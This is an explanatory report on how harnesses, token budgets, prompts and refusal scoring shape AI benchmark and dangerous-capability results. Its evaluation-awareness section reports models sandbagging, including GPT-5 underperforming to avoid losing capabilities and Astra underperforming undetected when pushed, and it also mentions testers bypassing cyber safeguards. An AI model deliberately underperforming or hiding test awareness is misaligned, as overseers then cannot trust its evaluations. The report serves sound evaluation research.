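OpenAI had already reported in May 2026 that GPT-5.5 did better on its cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where a model attempts attacks, when the harness used compaction. The compaction preserved relevant context as the interaction grew longer. This result concerns compaction alone, whereas both ARC-AGI-3 comparisons combined it with retained reasoning. It is again a developer's test of its own model. A low score has more serious consequences here than in a puzzle game, because a system that fails with a harness that loses context may succeed for an attacker who uses a better one.

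Epoch AI, a research organization that runs its own evaluations, compared the effect of the set-up on a single-question test with its effect on an agent task. The first was GPQA Diamond, where Epoch AI tried different prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI. The average scores ranged from 74 to 80 percent. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* presents this range as variation caused by the configuration, but Epoch found that the differences were not statistically significant. GPQA Diamond has only 198 questions, so a score of 77 percent has a standard error of

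√(0.77 × 0.23 / 198) ≈ 0.03

or 3 points. Scores of 74 and 80 percent are each only one standard error away. Epoch also saw variation in this range when it kept the same implementation.

The agent task was SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software problems that a model has to fix. According to The Decoder's report, changing only the harness moved GPT-5's score by up to 11 points and Kimi K2 Thinking's by up to 15. Gaps that large on 500 problems are unlikely to be due to chance. Epoch, which calls the harness the scaffold, considers the choice of scaffold the biggest single influence on the score.

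These gaps can't be attributed to context management, though, because the comparison changed whole harnesses, which also differ in their tools, instructions and control logic. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) also describes the benchmark as increasingly contaminated and recommends a replacement. Contamination may affect a model's scores on every harness, so the gaps are still evidence that the harness matters, but they are a less reliable guide to how much it would matter on problems the model had never seen.

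The programming interface can unintentionally have the same kind of effect. Epoch AI says in its description of its methods that it runs OpenAI models through Chat Completions, an older interface that OpenAI advises against. This hardly matters on GPQA Diamond, where the model answers one question and has no earlier reasoning to lose. But in a coding task with many tool calls, a harness built on that interface could discard the model's reasoning after each call.

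### Token budgets, hardware and faulty connections

Context management is different from the token budget, which limits how many tokens a model can use over the whole task. The context window limits how much the model can read at one time. A larger budget can raise a model's score even if the harness handles context the same way, as in the UK AI Security Institute's cyberattack tests.

A larger budget can't explain Astra's result, because the Standard runs cost 1.5 to 2.5 times as much as the Provider Adapter runs at the same effort level. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses at the same effort level, it used 49 percent fewer tokens in total with the Provider Adapter.

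The two effects interact when an evaluator sets a spending limit. A model that has to work out a game again at every step spends more on each move, so it reaches the limit in fewer moves. ARC Prize's testing policy caps a run at $10,000, and all 12 of Astra's runs exceeded that amount. If the cap had been enforced, Astra would have lost its memory under the Standard harness and also spent part of its limited budget working out the game again.

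Hardware limits also affect scores. Anthropic found that changing these limits alone moved scores on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks for agents, by 6 points. A program that runs out of memory can fail even if the model has a perfect record of what it has done.

Faults in the service that runs a model can also look like memory problems. The Decoder reports that Epoch tested GLM-4.6, an open model, through 15 providers. The model scored around 80 percent on GPQA Diamond through some providers and less than 40 percent through others. The errors Epoch found across providers included truncated replies, incorrectly transmitted settings and token limits lower than advertised, any of which could also cut short an agent's history. GPQA Diamond has no long history to manage, so better compaction would not have closed the gap.

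### A common harness or the model's own

ARC Prize argues that a minimal harness gives every model the same conditions and leaves less room for human engineering to raise the score. The Decoder reports that in ARC Prize's tests with Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 percent on a familiar game with a hand-crafted harness and 0 percent on an unfamiliar one. Much of the 97.1 percent score must have come from strategies that people had built into the harness.

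However, identical conditions can favor some models over others. OpenAI trains its models to reason privately and keeps that reasoning in the conversation, so a harness that discards it removes something the models have learned to rely on. A model that put more of its reasoning in its visible replies would lose less. The R1 template likewise suited some base models better than others. A common harness keeps the software the same, but the scores still depend partly on how well each model works with that software.

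OpenAI argues that comparisons should use the settings it deploys in its own products, because they best match real use. This is a good reason to use them when measuring what customers can do with Astra. TNW notes that any developer can turn these features on. But if each provider supplies its own context management, a higher score may reflect a better summarizing method rather than a better model. In its own guidance from May, OpenAI recommends a shared harness, or a fixed set of standard ones, for controlled comparisons, and says that evaluators who optimize the set-up for each model should label the result as a comparison of systems.

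François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, proposes a different rule. The Decoder reports that he rejects harnesses made for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings available to every user of the interface. He acknowledges that using different settings for different providers may create a "parity issue", but considers this acceptable if evaluators report the settings and the cost. His rule would exclude the hand-crafted harness that failed on an unfamiliar game and allow retained reasoning and compaction, which OpenAI built for general use. It seems a better test of fairness than whether the software is identical.

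ARC Prize now treats the two harnesses as tests of different things and reports their results separately. It still expects a future artificial general intelligence to solve the games with the Standard harness. That is a reasonable goal, but Astra's results show that failing to meet it is weak evidence that a model can't learn new games.

So far, Astra's lead over Opus 5 has been shown only on the Standard harness. TNW reports that Opus 5 went from scoring 30.2 percent to clearing every level when it used a harness built by Nvidia. If that harness contained no knowledge of the games, much of the 32-point gap between the two models may come from how well each works with only its own notes. If Nvidia designed it around ARC-AGI-3, the result reflects Nvidia's engineering more than Opus 5's ability. Testing Opus 5 with Anthropic's general context features would be a fairer comparison with Astra's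 99.9 percent.

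## From a score to a claim about what a model can do

GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9 percent with another. The higher score is good evidence that the model can solve the games, and the lower score is only weak evidence against that. In general, a capability evaluation provides stronger evidence when the model succeeds than when it fails.

### What a success or a failure shows

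If the evaluator has ruled out shortcuts and leaked answers, a success shows that a model can do the task under the test conditions. A failure shows inability only if the elicitation was good enough that a capable model would have succeeded.

Bayes' theorem shows how much each result should change an evaluator's mind. Let *p* be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability. Let *e* be the chance that it passes if it has the ability, and *f* the chance that it passes without it, through a shortcut, a leaked answer or luck. The probability that the model has the ability is then

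after a success: pe / [pe + (1 − p)f]

after a failure: p(1 − e) / [p(1 − e) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

The table starts from even odds, with *p* at 0.5.

| Test | e | f | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good elicitation, few shortcuts | 0.95 | 0.01 | 99% | 5% |
| Poor elicitation, few shortcuts | 0.20 | 0.01 | 95% | 45% |
| Good elicitation, many shortcuts | 0.95 | 0.50 | 66% | 9% |

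When elicitation is poor, a success is still convincing evidence that a model has a capability, but a failure is only weak evidence that it lacks one. Shortcuts weaken the evidence from a success more than the evidence from a failure. They led METR to cut its time-horizon estimate for GPT-5.4 from 13 hours to 6.

Even a genuine success is evidence only about conditions like those of the test. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5, the safety report published with the model, describes a test by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). The model had to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, which AISI estimates would take an expert 20 hours. It succeeded in one of ten attempts. AISI judged that this may indicate an ability to attack small, weakly defended networks that an intruder has already entered. The simulation left out defensive tools, so the success provides little evidence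 that the model could attack well-defended networks.

The same result shows how easily a test can miss an ability. A model with a true success rate of 10 percent would fail all ten attempts 35 percent of the time. OpenAI allows 16 attempts at each of its own 15 simulated attacks, and GPT-5.5 failed all 16 attempts at one of them. A model with a true success rate of 17 percent would do the same about 5 percent of the time.

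### Ruling out a dangerous ability

Underestimating a model matters most when a developer uses a low score to conclude that it lacks a dangerous ability, because the developer may then release it without the necessary protections. In *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) call such a missed ability a false negative and argue that deeper access to models would make false negatives rarer. False positives also cause problems, such as needless delays and restrictions, but further tests can correct them. If a false negative leads a developer to publish a model's weights, the developer cannot recall them.

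Developers use test scores to rule out capabilities. OpenAI sets its threshold for "High" capability in AI self-improvement at the level of a competent mid-career research engineer. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI writes that its test results "indicate we can rule this out for GPT-5.4 Thinking". (The sentence names the previous model and was probably carried over from its system card.) Yet OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes capability results as a lower bound, because more prompting, fine-tuning, longer runs or a different harness could draw out more capability.

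A lower bound can't show by itself that a model is below a level of concern. If a model scores 20 percent and the level of concern is 50 percent, the developer also needs a reason to believe that better elicitation would add less than 30 points. To account for this uncertainty, the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to include safety margins when they decide whether a risk is acceptable (Apollo Research, 2026).

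### Three claims and the set-up each needs

In its guidance from May 2026, OpenAI distinguishes three kinds of claim that an evaluation can support.

| Claim | Set-up |
|---|---|
| Capability under strong elicitation: the system can do this type of task | The strongest credible harness, tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably use |
| Controlled comparison: one system does better than another | The same tasks, scoring and budget, with a shared harness or a fixed set of harnesses chosen in advance |
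| Safeguard performance: the protections withstand a given kind of attack | The strongest credible attack by the kind of attacker in question, with a defined budget |

Evaluators often need different runs for different claims, as Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 illustrate.

METR's time horizons are an example of a controlled comparison. METR uses the same tasks, scoring and small set of harnesses for all the estimates it reports together. When it expanded the tasks and moved to new software, it retested models so that readers would not mistake a change in the test for a change in the models.

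OpenAI suggests its own coding agent, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness for comparing coding agents. Others can inspect its open-source code, but OpenAI's models may be better adapted to it than competing models are. A fixed set of harnesses from several developers would reduce this risk.

Testers attacking a model's safeguards also need strong elicitation. AISI's expert testers found a way around GPT-5.5's cyber protections that worked on all the malicious requests OpenAI had supplied, and they built a custom harness to apply it over long interactions. Trying each request once in plain words would have supported only the much narrower claim that the model resists simple requests.

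### Why a larger budget can raise the score

As noted in the first section, AISI found that raising the token budget from 10 million to 100 million improved performance on simulated cyberattacks by up to 59 percent. The wording suggests a relative gain. If so, the model that gained the most would complete about 16 steps of an attack with the larger budget for every 10 it completed with the smaller one, and other models would gain less.

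Performance was still rising at 100 million tokens. This makes the score a lower bound because any run that would have succeeded later counts as a failure. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, record the number of tokens *κᵢ* that each run *i* had used when it first succeeded. For tasks marked right or wrong, the score at budget *t* is the share of all *N* runs that had succeeded by then:

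S(t) = (number of runs with κᵢ ≤ t) / N

This curve can't fall as the budget grows. To estimate whether it is still rising at the largest budget, the researchers compare the score there with the score at half that budget:

slope = [S(cap) − S(cap/2)] / log₁₀ 2

If a model scores 40 percent with 5 million tokens and 43 percent with 10 million, the slope is 3/0.301, or about 10 points for every tenfold increase in tokens. The researchers treat a slope below 1 as a plateau.

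McFadyen and colleagues, all at AISI, tested six models from OpenAI and Anthropic on five benchmarks outside cybersecurity. The table compares the models' scores at a typical published budget with their scores at the largest budget tested. Where published budgets vary, it uses the top of the range.

| Benchmark | Typical budget in tokens | Largest budget in tokens | Average gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
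| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software problems) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

These gains are hard to compare because the budgets grew by different factors. HealthBench's budget grew more than 600-fold with almost no effect, which is good evidence that more tokens alone don't help there. SWE-Bench Pro's budget less than doubled. In AISI's *More compute, more capability*, an increase from 1 million to 10 million tokens raised performance on the two software benchmarks by about 25 percent. The FrontierMath result is imprecise because it comes from only 12 problems.

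A plateau shows that more tokens stopped helping in that set-up, but it doesn't prove that the model has reached its limit. McFadyen and colleagues point out that poor context management or a cap on the number of turns can flatten the curve.

A fixed token budget can also hide progress from one model to the next. Tasks that take people longer tend to need more tokens, so a small budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimated the length of cyber tasks, measured by how long they take people, that the leading models complete 80 percent of the time. Raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimate from about 2 hours to 14 hours. The larger budget also made the trend over the past year's models about 60 percent steeper, because newer models gained more from the extra tokens.

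AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens and perhaps 30 percent with 50 million. Such an increase could take a model past a risk threshold. Attackers could often afford these budgets, since AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60.

### Which version to test for risk

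A model that refuses a dangerous task may score low even though it can do the task. Evaluators therefore need to choose between the deployed model, a version trained not to refuse, and the base model.

The deployed model, with its filters and other protections, is the right one to test when estimating what an ordinary user can get from the product. But its score doesn't show what someone could get by bypassing those protections. To estimate that, evaluators can use what developers call a helpful-only model, which OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) defines as one post-trained to answer any request, even a harmful one.

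Like a helpful-only model, a base model has no refusal training, but it is usually a poor substitute because it also lacks the post-training that helps a model carry out requests and use tools over many steps. A helpful-only model can have that post-training, so it usually gives a better estimate of what an attacker could get after defeating the safeguards.

OpenAI gives some outside testers versions of its models with fewer protections. For GPT-5.5, it gave both AISI and its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a version representative of the launch model and another with reduced refusals for cyber tasks. In part of its testing, CAISI used the first version and switched to the second when the model refused. This works when the refusal is obvious, but if a model gives a weaker answer without indicating it, the tester may not know to switch.

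OpenAI also tested Astra on two benchmarks for exploiting software flaws, at first without production safeguards. Astra scored 100 percent on one of them, ExploitBench, compared with 78.5 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. But removing the safeguards around a model doesn't remove its own tendency to refuse, so a model tested this way may still decline some tasks.

When the tested version refuses to answer, the evaluator has to decide how to score the refusal. On tests of biological and chemical capability, OpenAI counts refusals as successes, which gives a cautious upper estimate. This table shows the effect on two invented models, each asked 100 questions.

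| | Correct | Wrong | Refused | Refusals count as failures | Refusals count as successes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older model | 60 | 30 | 10 | 60% | 70% |
| Newer model | 45 | 20 | 35 | 45% | 80% |

The newer model appears worse under one rule and better under the other, although both models correctly answered about two-thirds of the questions they attempted. Astra refused notably more often than earlier models on some tests, and OpenAI attributes most of the very large jumps in Astra's scores to safety training rather than greater capability. The method is reasonable for a cautious decision about risk, but it makes the scores a poor measure of progress. Testing a helpful-only version would leave far fewer refusals to interpret.

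Some products need their own tests even when they share the same weights. OpenAI generally treats GPT-5.5's safety results as a good guide to GPT-5.5 Pro, which is the same model run with extra parallel compute. It tests Pro separately where it judges that the extra compute could materially change the risk. AISI's budget results suggest that this is true of cyber tasks.

Outside testers have less choice. Charnock and colleagues report that these testers can often only query a model and read its output, sometimes including its chain of thought. They may also have little time. Apollo Research and AISI, for example, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5.

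The developers of the leading commercial models don't publish the base versions, so outsiders generally can't repeat the comparisons between base and tuned versions described earlier. They can't measure what post-training added, or check whether the training that produced a helpful-only version also damaged some of its abilities. This makes a low score from that version harder to interpret.

Fine-tuning is another way to check whether the prompt held a score down. If a little training on separate examples raises the score sharply, the original prompt may have failed to elicit an ability the model already had, but the training may also have taught it something new. If the score barely moves, the evaluator has more reason to think the prompt's wording was not the main problem, although other training might still have raised it.

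The distinction between eliciting a capability and teaching it matters less for a model with public weights, because a malicious user can train the model too. OpenAI therefore fine-tuned its gpt-oss models before release to estimate their worst-case capabilities. Few outside groups have the resources to repeat these experiments, so OpenAI asked external assessors to review its methods and results instead. OpenAI changed the final procedure in response to their comments, but a review is weaker evidence than an independent replication.

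### When the prompt reveals the test

A prompt can also contain cues that the model is being tested, or that a high score would have bad consequences. In this sense, evaluation awareness is an effect of context. If the model underperforms on purpose in response, a low score can understate what it is able to do.

Apollo Research's test of GPT-5.5, mentioned in the first section, gave the model a reason to score below 50 percent by suggesting that it could lose abilities or not be released if it scored high. According to OpenAI's system card, the model still answered 99.6 percent of the questions correctly. However, 52 percent of the samples with this incentive showed moderate or stronger signs of evaluation awareness, while none of the samples without it did. In some samples, the model explicitly identified the test as one for "sandbagging", the usual term for deliberate underperformance.

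In the experiment, the added context greatly increased the visible signs of awareness but did not noticeably lower the score. Models don't always behave this way. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 underperformed in some tests to avoid losing capabilities.

The reason GPT-5.5 answered correctly is less clear. It may have recognized a test of honesty, in which case it might behave differently if it believed the threat. The figures provide some evidence against this explanation, because the model also answered correctly nearly every time when it showed no clear sign of recognizing the test. Even if every wrong answer came from the 48 percent of samples without such signs, accuracy in that group would still be about 99.2 percent.

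But a model can recognize a test without writing that it has, so the 0 percent in the comparison condition doesn't prove that the model was unaware of being tested. The experiment also used questions that GPT-5.5 could nearly always answer, so it provides little evidence about long, difficult tasks, where a deliberate failure would be much harder to distinguish from a genuine one.

Forkast quotes Apollo's warning that fewer visible signs of evaluation awareness in a later model could mean that the model is less aware or that its awareness is harder to see. Forkast concludes that GPT-5.6 Sol has learned to keep its awareness internal, because the model reasons about grading more often than its predecessor at the same reasoning effort. That comparison shows that the model still thinks about being graded, but not that it hides anything. METR (2026) saw substantial reasoning about the evaluation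 environment in GPT-5.6 Sol, and says that if future models show much less bad behavior, it might worry that they have learned to avoid detection.

Some evidence suggests that a model could hide deliberate underperformance. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform without detection in tests that pushed it to do so. This shows that Astra can do so when instructed, not that it tends to do so unprompted. Still, an evaluator can't rule out underperformance just because the model's reasoning contains nothing suspicious.

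Evaluation awareness is a greater problem for judging how a model will choose to behave than for judging what it can do. In a LessWrong post, Ivanov notes that Apollo cited strong evaluation awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6. A model can behave well only because it detects a test. Detecting a test doesn't let it solve problems beyond its ability, so in capability measurements awareness mainly weakens the evidence from failures.

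### Can elicitation go too far?

A model may fail a task only because the prompt was poor, so an evaluator could keep trying prompts until one works. But an unlimited search can overfit the test or produce a prompt that supplies the answer, and the score would then overstate what the model can do.

Overfitting can happen by chance alone. Suppose an evaluator tries 20 prompts, and the model's true accuracy with each is 50 percent. On 100 questions, each measured score has a standard error of 5 points. If the errors were independent, the highest of the 20 scores would average about 59 percent, even though no prompt is better than the others. In practice, the errors are correlated because every prompt is tested on the same questions, so the overestimate would be smaller.

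Testing the chosen prompt on questions held out from the search removes this bias. *Best Practice*, a guide by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, suggests keeping 2 to 5 questions for early exploration, 70 to 80 percent for tuning and 20 to 30 percent for the final test. With a small benchmark, this split makes the final score imprecise. If only 25 of 100 questions remain for the final test, the standard error at 50 percent accuracy is 10 percentage points. The guide acknowledges that the number of questions in each part matters more than the percentages.

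Held-out questions don't help if the procedure gives away the answer. In one of their two conditions, McFadyen and colleagues told the model whether each answer was correct and let it submit up to 999 answers. This would reveal the answer to any four-option question, so they removed the multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam. On the remaining questions, the larger budget raised the score by 15.5 points with this feedback and by 8.3 points without it.

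Even in runs without feedback, the researchers gave credit if any submitted answer was correct. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, where models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. Someone asking for medical advice has no answer key and can't pick out the best of many replies. An attacker can often tell which attempt succeeded, because an attempt to break into a computer either works or fails. The same feedback may therefore be unrealistic in one evaluation and appropriate in another.

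Another reply is to fix the effort in advance, for example by giving each model in a comparison the same number of trial prompts and the same token budget, so that none leads just because someone worked harder on it. This makes the comparison fairer, but it doesn't determine how much effort is realistic.

The limits in a safeguard test should match those of a plausible user. OpenAI warns that a test with too large a budget could overstate how likely or severe an attack is. AISI and Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, recommend looking at the cost per success, the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If each attempt costs $10 and 5 percent succeed, a success costs $200 on average. Many criminals could afford that, so a 5 percent success rate would not be reassuring.

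The cost per success also helps to choose a budget. With a very small budget, almost nothing succeeds, so each success is expensive. The cost per success falls as the budget grows, then rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that have already gone wrong. The budget where it is lowest is sensible for modeling someone who wants value for money, but too low for modeling a government that wants to break into one particular network and will pay far more for a single success.

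## Testing several prompts and reporting the results

An evaluator who tries only one prompt can't tell how much the score would change if she worded the question differently. The usual error bar covers only the choice of questions, and many studies don't report even that. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a review of 445 benchmark articles, of which only 16 percent used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing results.

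### What the usual error bar leaves out

If a model answers 70 percent of 500 questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

√(0.70 × 0.30 / 500) ≈ 0.0205

or 2.05 points. This is roughly how far the score would move if the evaluator drew another 500 questions of the same kind and asked them in the same way. The prompt appears nowhere in the formula. A model that loses 20 points when someone changes the punctuation gets the same error bar as one that never reacts to punctuation.

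If the claim is about the model with any reasonable prompt, the choice of prompt is a second source of error. Suppose the model's true accuracy varies between such prompts with a standard deviation of σ. If the evaluator tests *k* prompts on the same *n* questions, and the average accuracy is *p*, the standard error of that average is about

√(p(1 − p)/n + σ²/k)

The table assumes an accuracy of 70 percent and a σ of 4 points.

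| Questions | Prompts | Answers to collect | Error from questions | Error from prompts | Total standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 1 | 500 | 2.05 | 4.00 | 4.5 |
| 5,000 | 1 | 5,000 | 0.65 | 4.00 | 4.1 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 2.05 | 1.26 | 2.4 |

With one prompt, the error would still be 4 points even with unlimited questions. Dividing the same total of 5,000 answers among ten prompts reduces the error to 2.4 points.

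The formula assumes that the prompts are independent random draws from all the reasonable ones. Often one person or one language model writes all ten, so the prompts share that writer's habits. If their effects had a correlation of 0.5, averaging over the ten prompts would reduce the prompt variance only from 16 to 8.8, and the total standard error would be 3.6 points instead of 2.4. Adding more prompts from the same source could never bring the standard error below 3.5 points.

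If a product always uses the same system prompt and template, variation across other prompts isn't an error in a claim about that product. Testing that prompt is enough, and 2.05 points is the right figure.

In *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026) measured how much this choice of claim matters for agents, where the harness corresponds to the prompt. They used a reliability coefficient that is 1 when a ranking would stay the same under new conditions and near 0 when the ranking is mostly noise. The coefficient was between 0.94 and 0.99 for fixed pairs of model and harness, but between 0.15 and 0.84 for the models themselves across harnesses. Adding an unlimited number of tasks would have raised the coefficient for the models themselves by at most about 0.10.

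The nine benchmarks in their main dataset had only two or three harnesses each, so the exact size of the harness effect is uncertain. But the limit on what extra tasks can do follows from the arithmetic, which also applies to prompts. With unlimited questions, the formula becomes

reliability = σ_M² / (σ_M² + σ_MP²/k)

Here σ_M is the standard deviation of the models' average scores, and σ_MP is the standard deviation of the interaction between model and prompt. The formula omits shifts that all models share because they don't affect the models' order. If σ_M is 5 points and σ_MP is 4, the reliability is 0.61 with one prompt and 0.94 with ten.

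### Mean, best, worst and spread

Suppose ten prompts give a model scores of 63, 66, 67, 69, 70, 70, 71, 73, 74 and 77 percent. An evaluator can summarize these scores in several ways.

| Summary | Value | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Mean over prompts | 70 | How well does the model do with an ordinary prompt? |
| Best prompt | 77 | How well can it do for someone who works on the prompt? |
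| Worst prompt | 63 | How badly can it do for someone who happens to choose an unsuitable one? |
| Spread | 14 | How much can the choice of prompt matter? |

The mean score across prompts is usually the right summary for comparing models, if the prompts resemble the ones people would use. The score on the best prompt is more relevant to a claim about strong elicitation, and the score on the worst prompt is more relevant to a product whose users know nothing about writing prompts.

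Like the spread, the best and worst scores become more extreme as the evaluator adds prompts, so she has to report how many she tried. Quantiles don't have this problem. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the 95th percentile as the level an expert prompt writer could reach and the 5th as the level for an inexperienced user. But with only ten prompts, the 95th percentile is close to the highest score.

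In the previous section's example, chance raised the best score among 20 equally good prompts. It also raises the best score when the prompts really differ. Suppose the evaluator tests each of ten prompts on a different set of 50 questions. The true accuracies still have a standard deviation of 4 points, but each measured score now has a standard error of 6.5. If the errors are roughly normal, the winning prompt will score about 82 percent on average, although its true accuracy is only about 73. It therefore needs another test on held-out questions. The worst score is too low for the same reason, so the measured scores are more spread out than the true accuracies.

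Using separate questions doesn't guarantee that she finds the best prompt. Du and colleagues found that the leading prompts were often too close to tell apart. Choosing the second-best of several similar prompts does little harm, but reporting the winner's first score would overstate the result by 9 points in this example.

### Estimating many prompts from few answers

Testing 100 prompts on all of MMLU's roughly 14,000 questions would take 1.4 million answers. An evaluator who wants only the mean can avoid generating nearly all of them by asking each question once, with a prompt chosen at random. With 500 questions and ten prompts, this takes 500 answers instead of 5,000, and the standard error is still about 2.4 points. But it leaves only 50 answers for each prompt, too few to show how the prompts differ.

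PromptEval, the method that Maia Polo and colleagues propose, estimates the whole distribution by filling in the missing results:

1. Test a small set of prompt and question pairs, chosen so that every prompt and every question appears about equally often.
2. Estimate a quality θᵢ for each prompt and a difficulty βⱼ for each question, using the equation below.
3. For each prompt, combine the real results on the questions it was paired with and the predicted probabilities for the rest.
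4. Sort the prompts' estimated scores and read off the median or any other quantile.

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − βⱼ)))

For example, a prompt of quality 0.5 has a 70 percent chance of success on a question of difficulty −0.35, but only 38 percent on one of difficulty 1. Because the estimate accounts for difficulty, a prompt isn't underrated if it happened to be tested on hard questions. Some versions of PromptEval also use features of the prompt's text, such as the number of line breaks, so that results from one prompt help estimate how well similar prompts perform.

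Maia Polo and colleagues tested the method on data from MMLU and two other benchmarks. They report accurate quantiles for 100 templates, using the computation needed for two to four ordinary single-prompt evaluations. The median was accurate with as few as 200 answers per task in most cases, but extreme quantiles usually needed more. The method is therefore least reliable for the best prompts, which may matter most to a safety evaluator.

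In the full MMLU results, from 15 open models, accuracy within a single subject typically varied by about 10 points between the best and worst templates. Average accuracy over all 57 subjects varied much less, and Llama-3-70B-Instruct came first with every template. One prompt may be enough to identify a clear leader on a broad benchmark, but not to judge how good a model is at one subject.

PromptEval's equation implies that a better prompt is better on every question. That is doubtful, because Sadrieh found that the best template varies from question to question. PromptEval's estimates of the prompts' average scores can still be roughly correct if the deviations cancel out, but there is little reason to trust its predictions for single questions.

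*Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that an estimator based on a mixture of distributions was more accurate at every budget than the basic method PromptEval builds on. Neither method used features of the prompts' text in that comparison, but PromptEval's strongest versions do, so the result doesn't establish which approach is better overall.

### Mixed models and the missing prompt term

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) recommends a related technique in AI 800-3, published in 2026. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, evaluators often confuse benchmark accuracy, which is how well a model does on the exact questions in the benchmark, with generalized accuracy, which is how well it would do on the wider population of similar questions. The usual standard error is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because the benchmark's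 questions are fixed.

NIST demonstrates how to estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. These express the log-odds of a correct answer as a sum of effects and treat some of them, such as question difficulty, as random draws from a distribution. In tests of 22 language models on three benchmarks, this method gave similar accuracies to simple averaging but narrower error bars. The narrower error bars depend on extra assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check.

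Mixed-effects models can also show what kind of variation lies behind an average. One set of language models scored about 83 percent both on word problems about small tables and on judging whether logical arguments were valid. On the table problems, the models answered a repeated question more consistently than on the logic task, but their accuracy varied more from question to question.

NIST's summary divides the variation into differences between questions and inconsistency on the same question, without a separate term for the prompt. An evaluator could add one by extending the earlier equation for shared shifts and interactions:

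log-odds of a correct answer = μ + aₘ + bₚ + cₘₚ + dⱼ

Here *aₘ*, *bₚ* and *cₘₚ* are again the effects of the model, the prompt and their interaction, but now in log-odds, and *dⱼ* is the easiness of question *j*. If she has tested only one prompt, she cannot estimate *bₚ* or *cₘₚ*, and no statistical technique can make up for the missing data.

Evaluators can run this analysis with evalstats, an open-source tool introduced in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026). The tool can compare prompts and models as two factors. It widens its intervals to account for the number of comparisons and marks results that are statistically tied.

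### Crossing the model version with the context

The same approach can separate the effect of instruction tuning from the effect of context. The evaluator tests the base and tuned versions with and without solved examples, and with and without the chat template. This makes eight conditions, all with the same questions, decoding settings and grader. The scores below are invented.

| Context | Base | Tuned | Tuned minus base |
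|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 40 | 58 | +18 |
| Examples | 62 | 66 | +4 |
| Template | 30 | 72 | +42 |
| Template and examples | 55 | 73 | +18 |

If only one row were tested, the measured gain from tuning could be 4 points or 42, depending on the row. The differences in this gain between rows are interactions. Without the template, examples raise the base version's score by 22 points and the tuned version's by 8, so the interaction is 8 − 22, or −14 points. Without examples, the template lowers the base score by 10 points and raises the tuned score by 14, an interaction of +24.

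Interactions are harder to measure than scores because each one combines four scores. If each score has an independent standard error of 2.05 points, the interaction has a standard error of 4.1. Both interactions above are more than three times that size. With examples in the prompt, however, the interaction with the template is +14 instead of +24. This 10-point change depends on all eight scores and has a standard error of 5.8, so it could easily be due to chance.

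Using the same questions in every condition reduces these errors, because a hard question then lowers the score in all of them. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) uses this approach to study two other conditions. Its mixed model includes their interaction and a separate baseline for each test item. The evaluator should also use several wordings in each condition, because the effect of a single wording that happens to work badly could be mistaken for an effect of the template.

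Scores close to 0 or 100 percent need extra care. An improvement from 50 to 60 percent is larger in points than one from 90 to 95, but smaller in log-odds (0.41 against 0.75). The sign of an interaction can therefore depend on whether it is measured in points or log-odds, so a report should give all eight raw scores.

Giving both versions identical text is useful for comparing how the two sets of weights respond, but less fair as a test of what each can do. In the table, the tuned version leads by 18 points on the bare question, but by only 11 when each gets its own best context (73 against 62).

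Capability comparisons are usually fairer when the same effort goes into choosing prompts for each model, provided that the candidate prompts suit that model. For example, a base model would have a better chance of showing its capability with ten unfinished exam papers than with ten instructions written for a chat assistant, because it was never trained to follow instructions.

### What current guidelines ask for

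The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes a similar position in its July 2026 guide. It advises evaluators always to grade outputs in the same way, but to standardize prompts and settings only as far as the purpose of the evaluation requires. It also advises them to record each change they make while tuning a prompt, the reason for it and its effect on the results.

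For the final runs, the guide recommends keeping complete logs, including those of any judge model, and recording the model version, provider, code version, prompt templates, and inference and scoring settings. It also recommends comparing early results with published ones, because a large discrepancy can reveal a fault such as a misconfigured chat template. It calls for standard errors or confidence intervals, but discusses prompts mainly as something to tune rather than as a source of uncertainty.

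NIST has also written guidance on running benchmarks, numbered AI 800-2. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presented it in January 2026 as an initial draft of voluntary practices, open for comment until March 31. The network's guide still linked to that draft in July.

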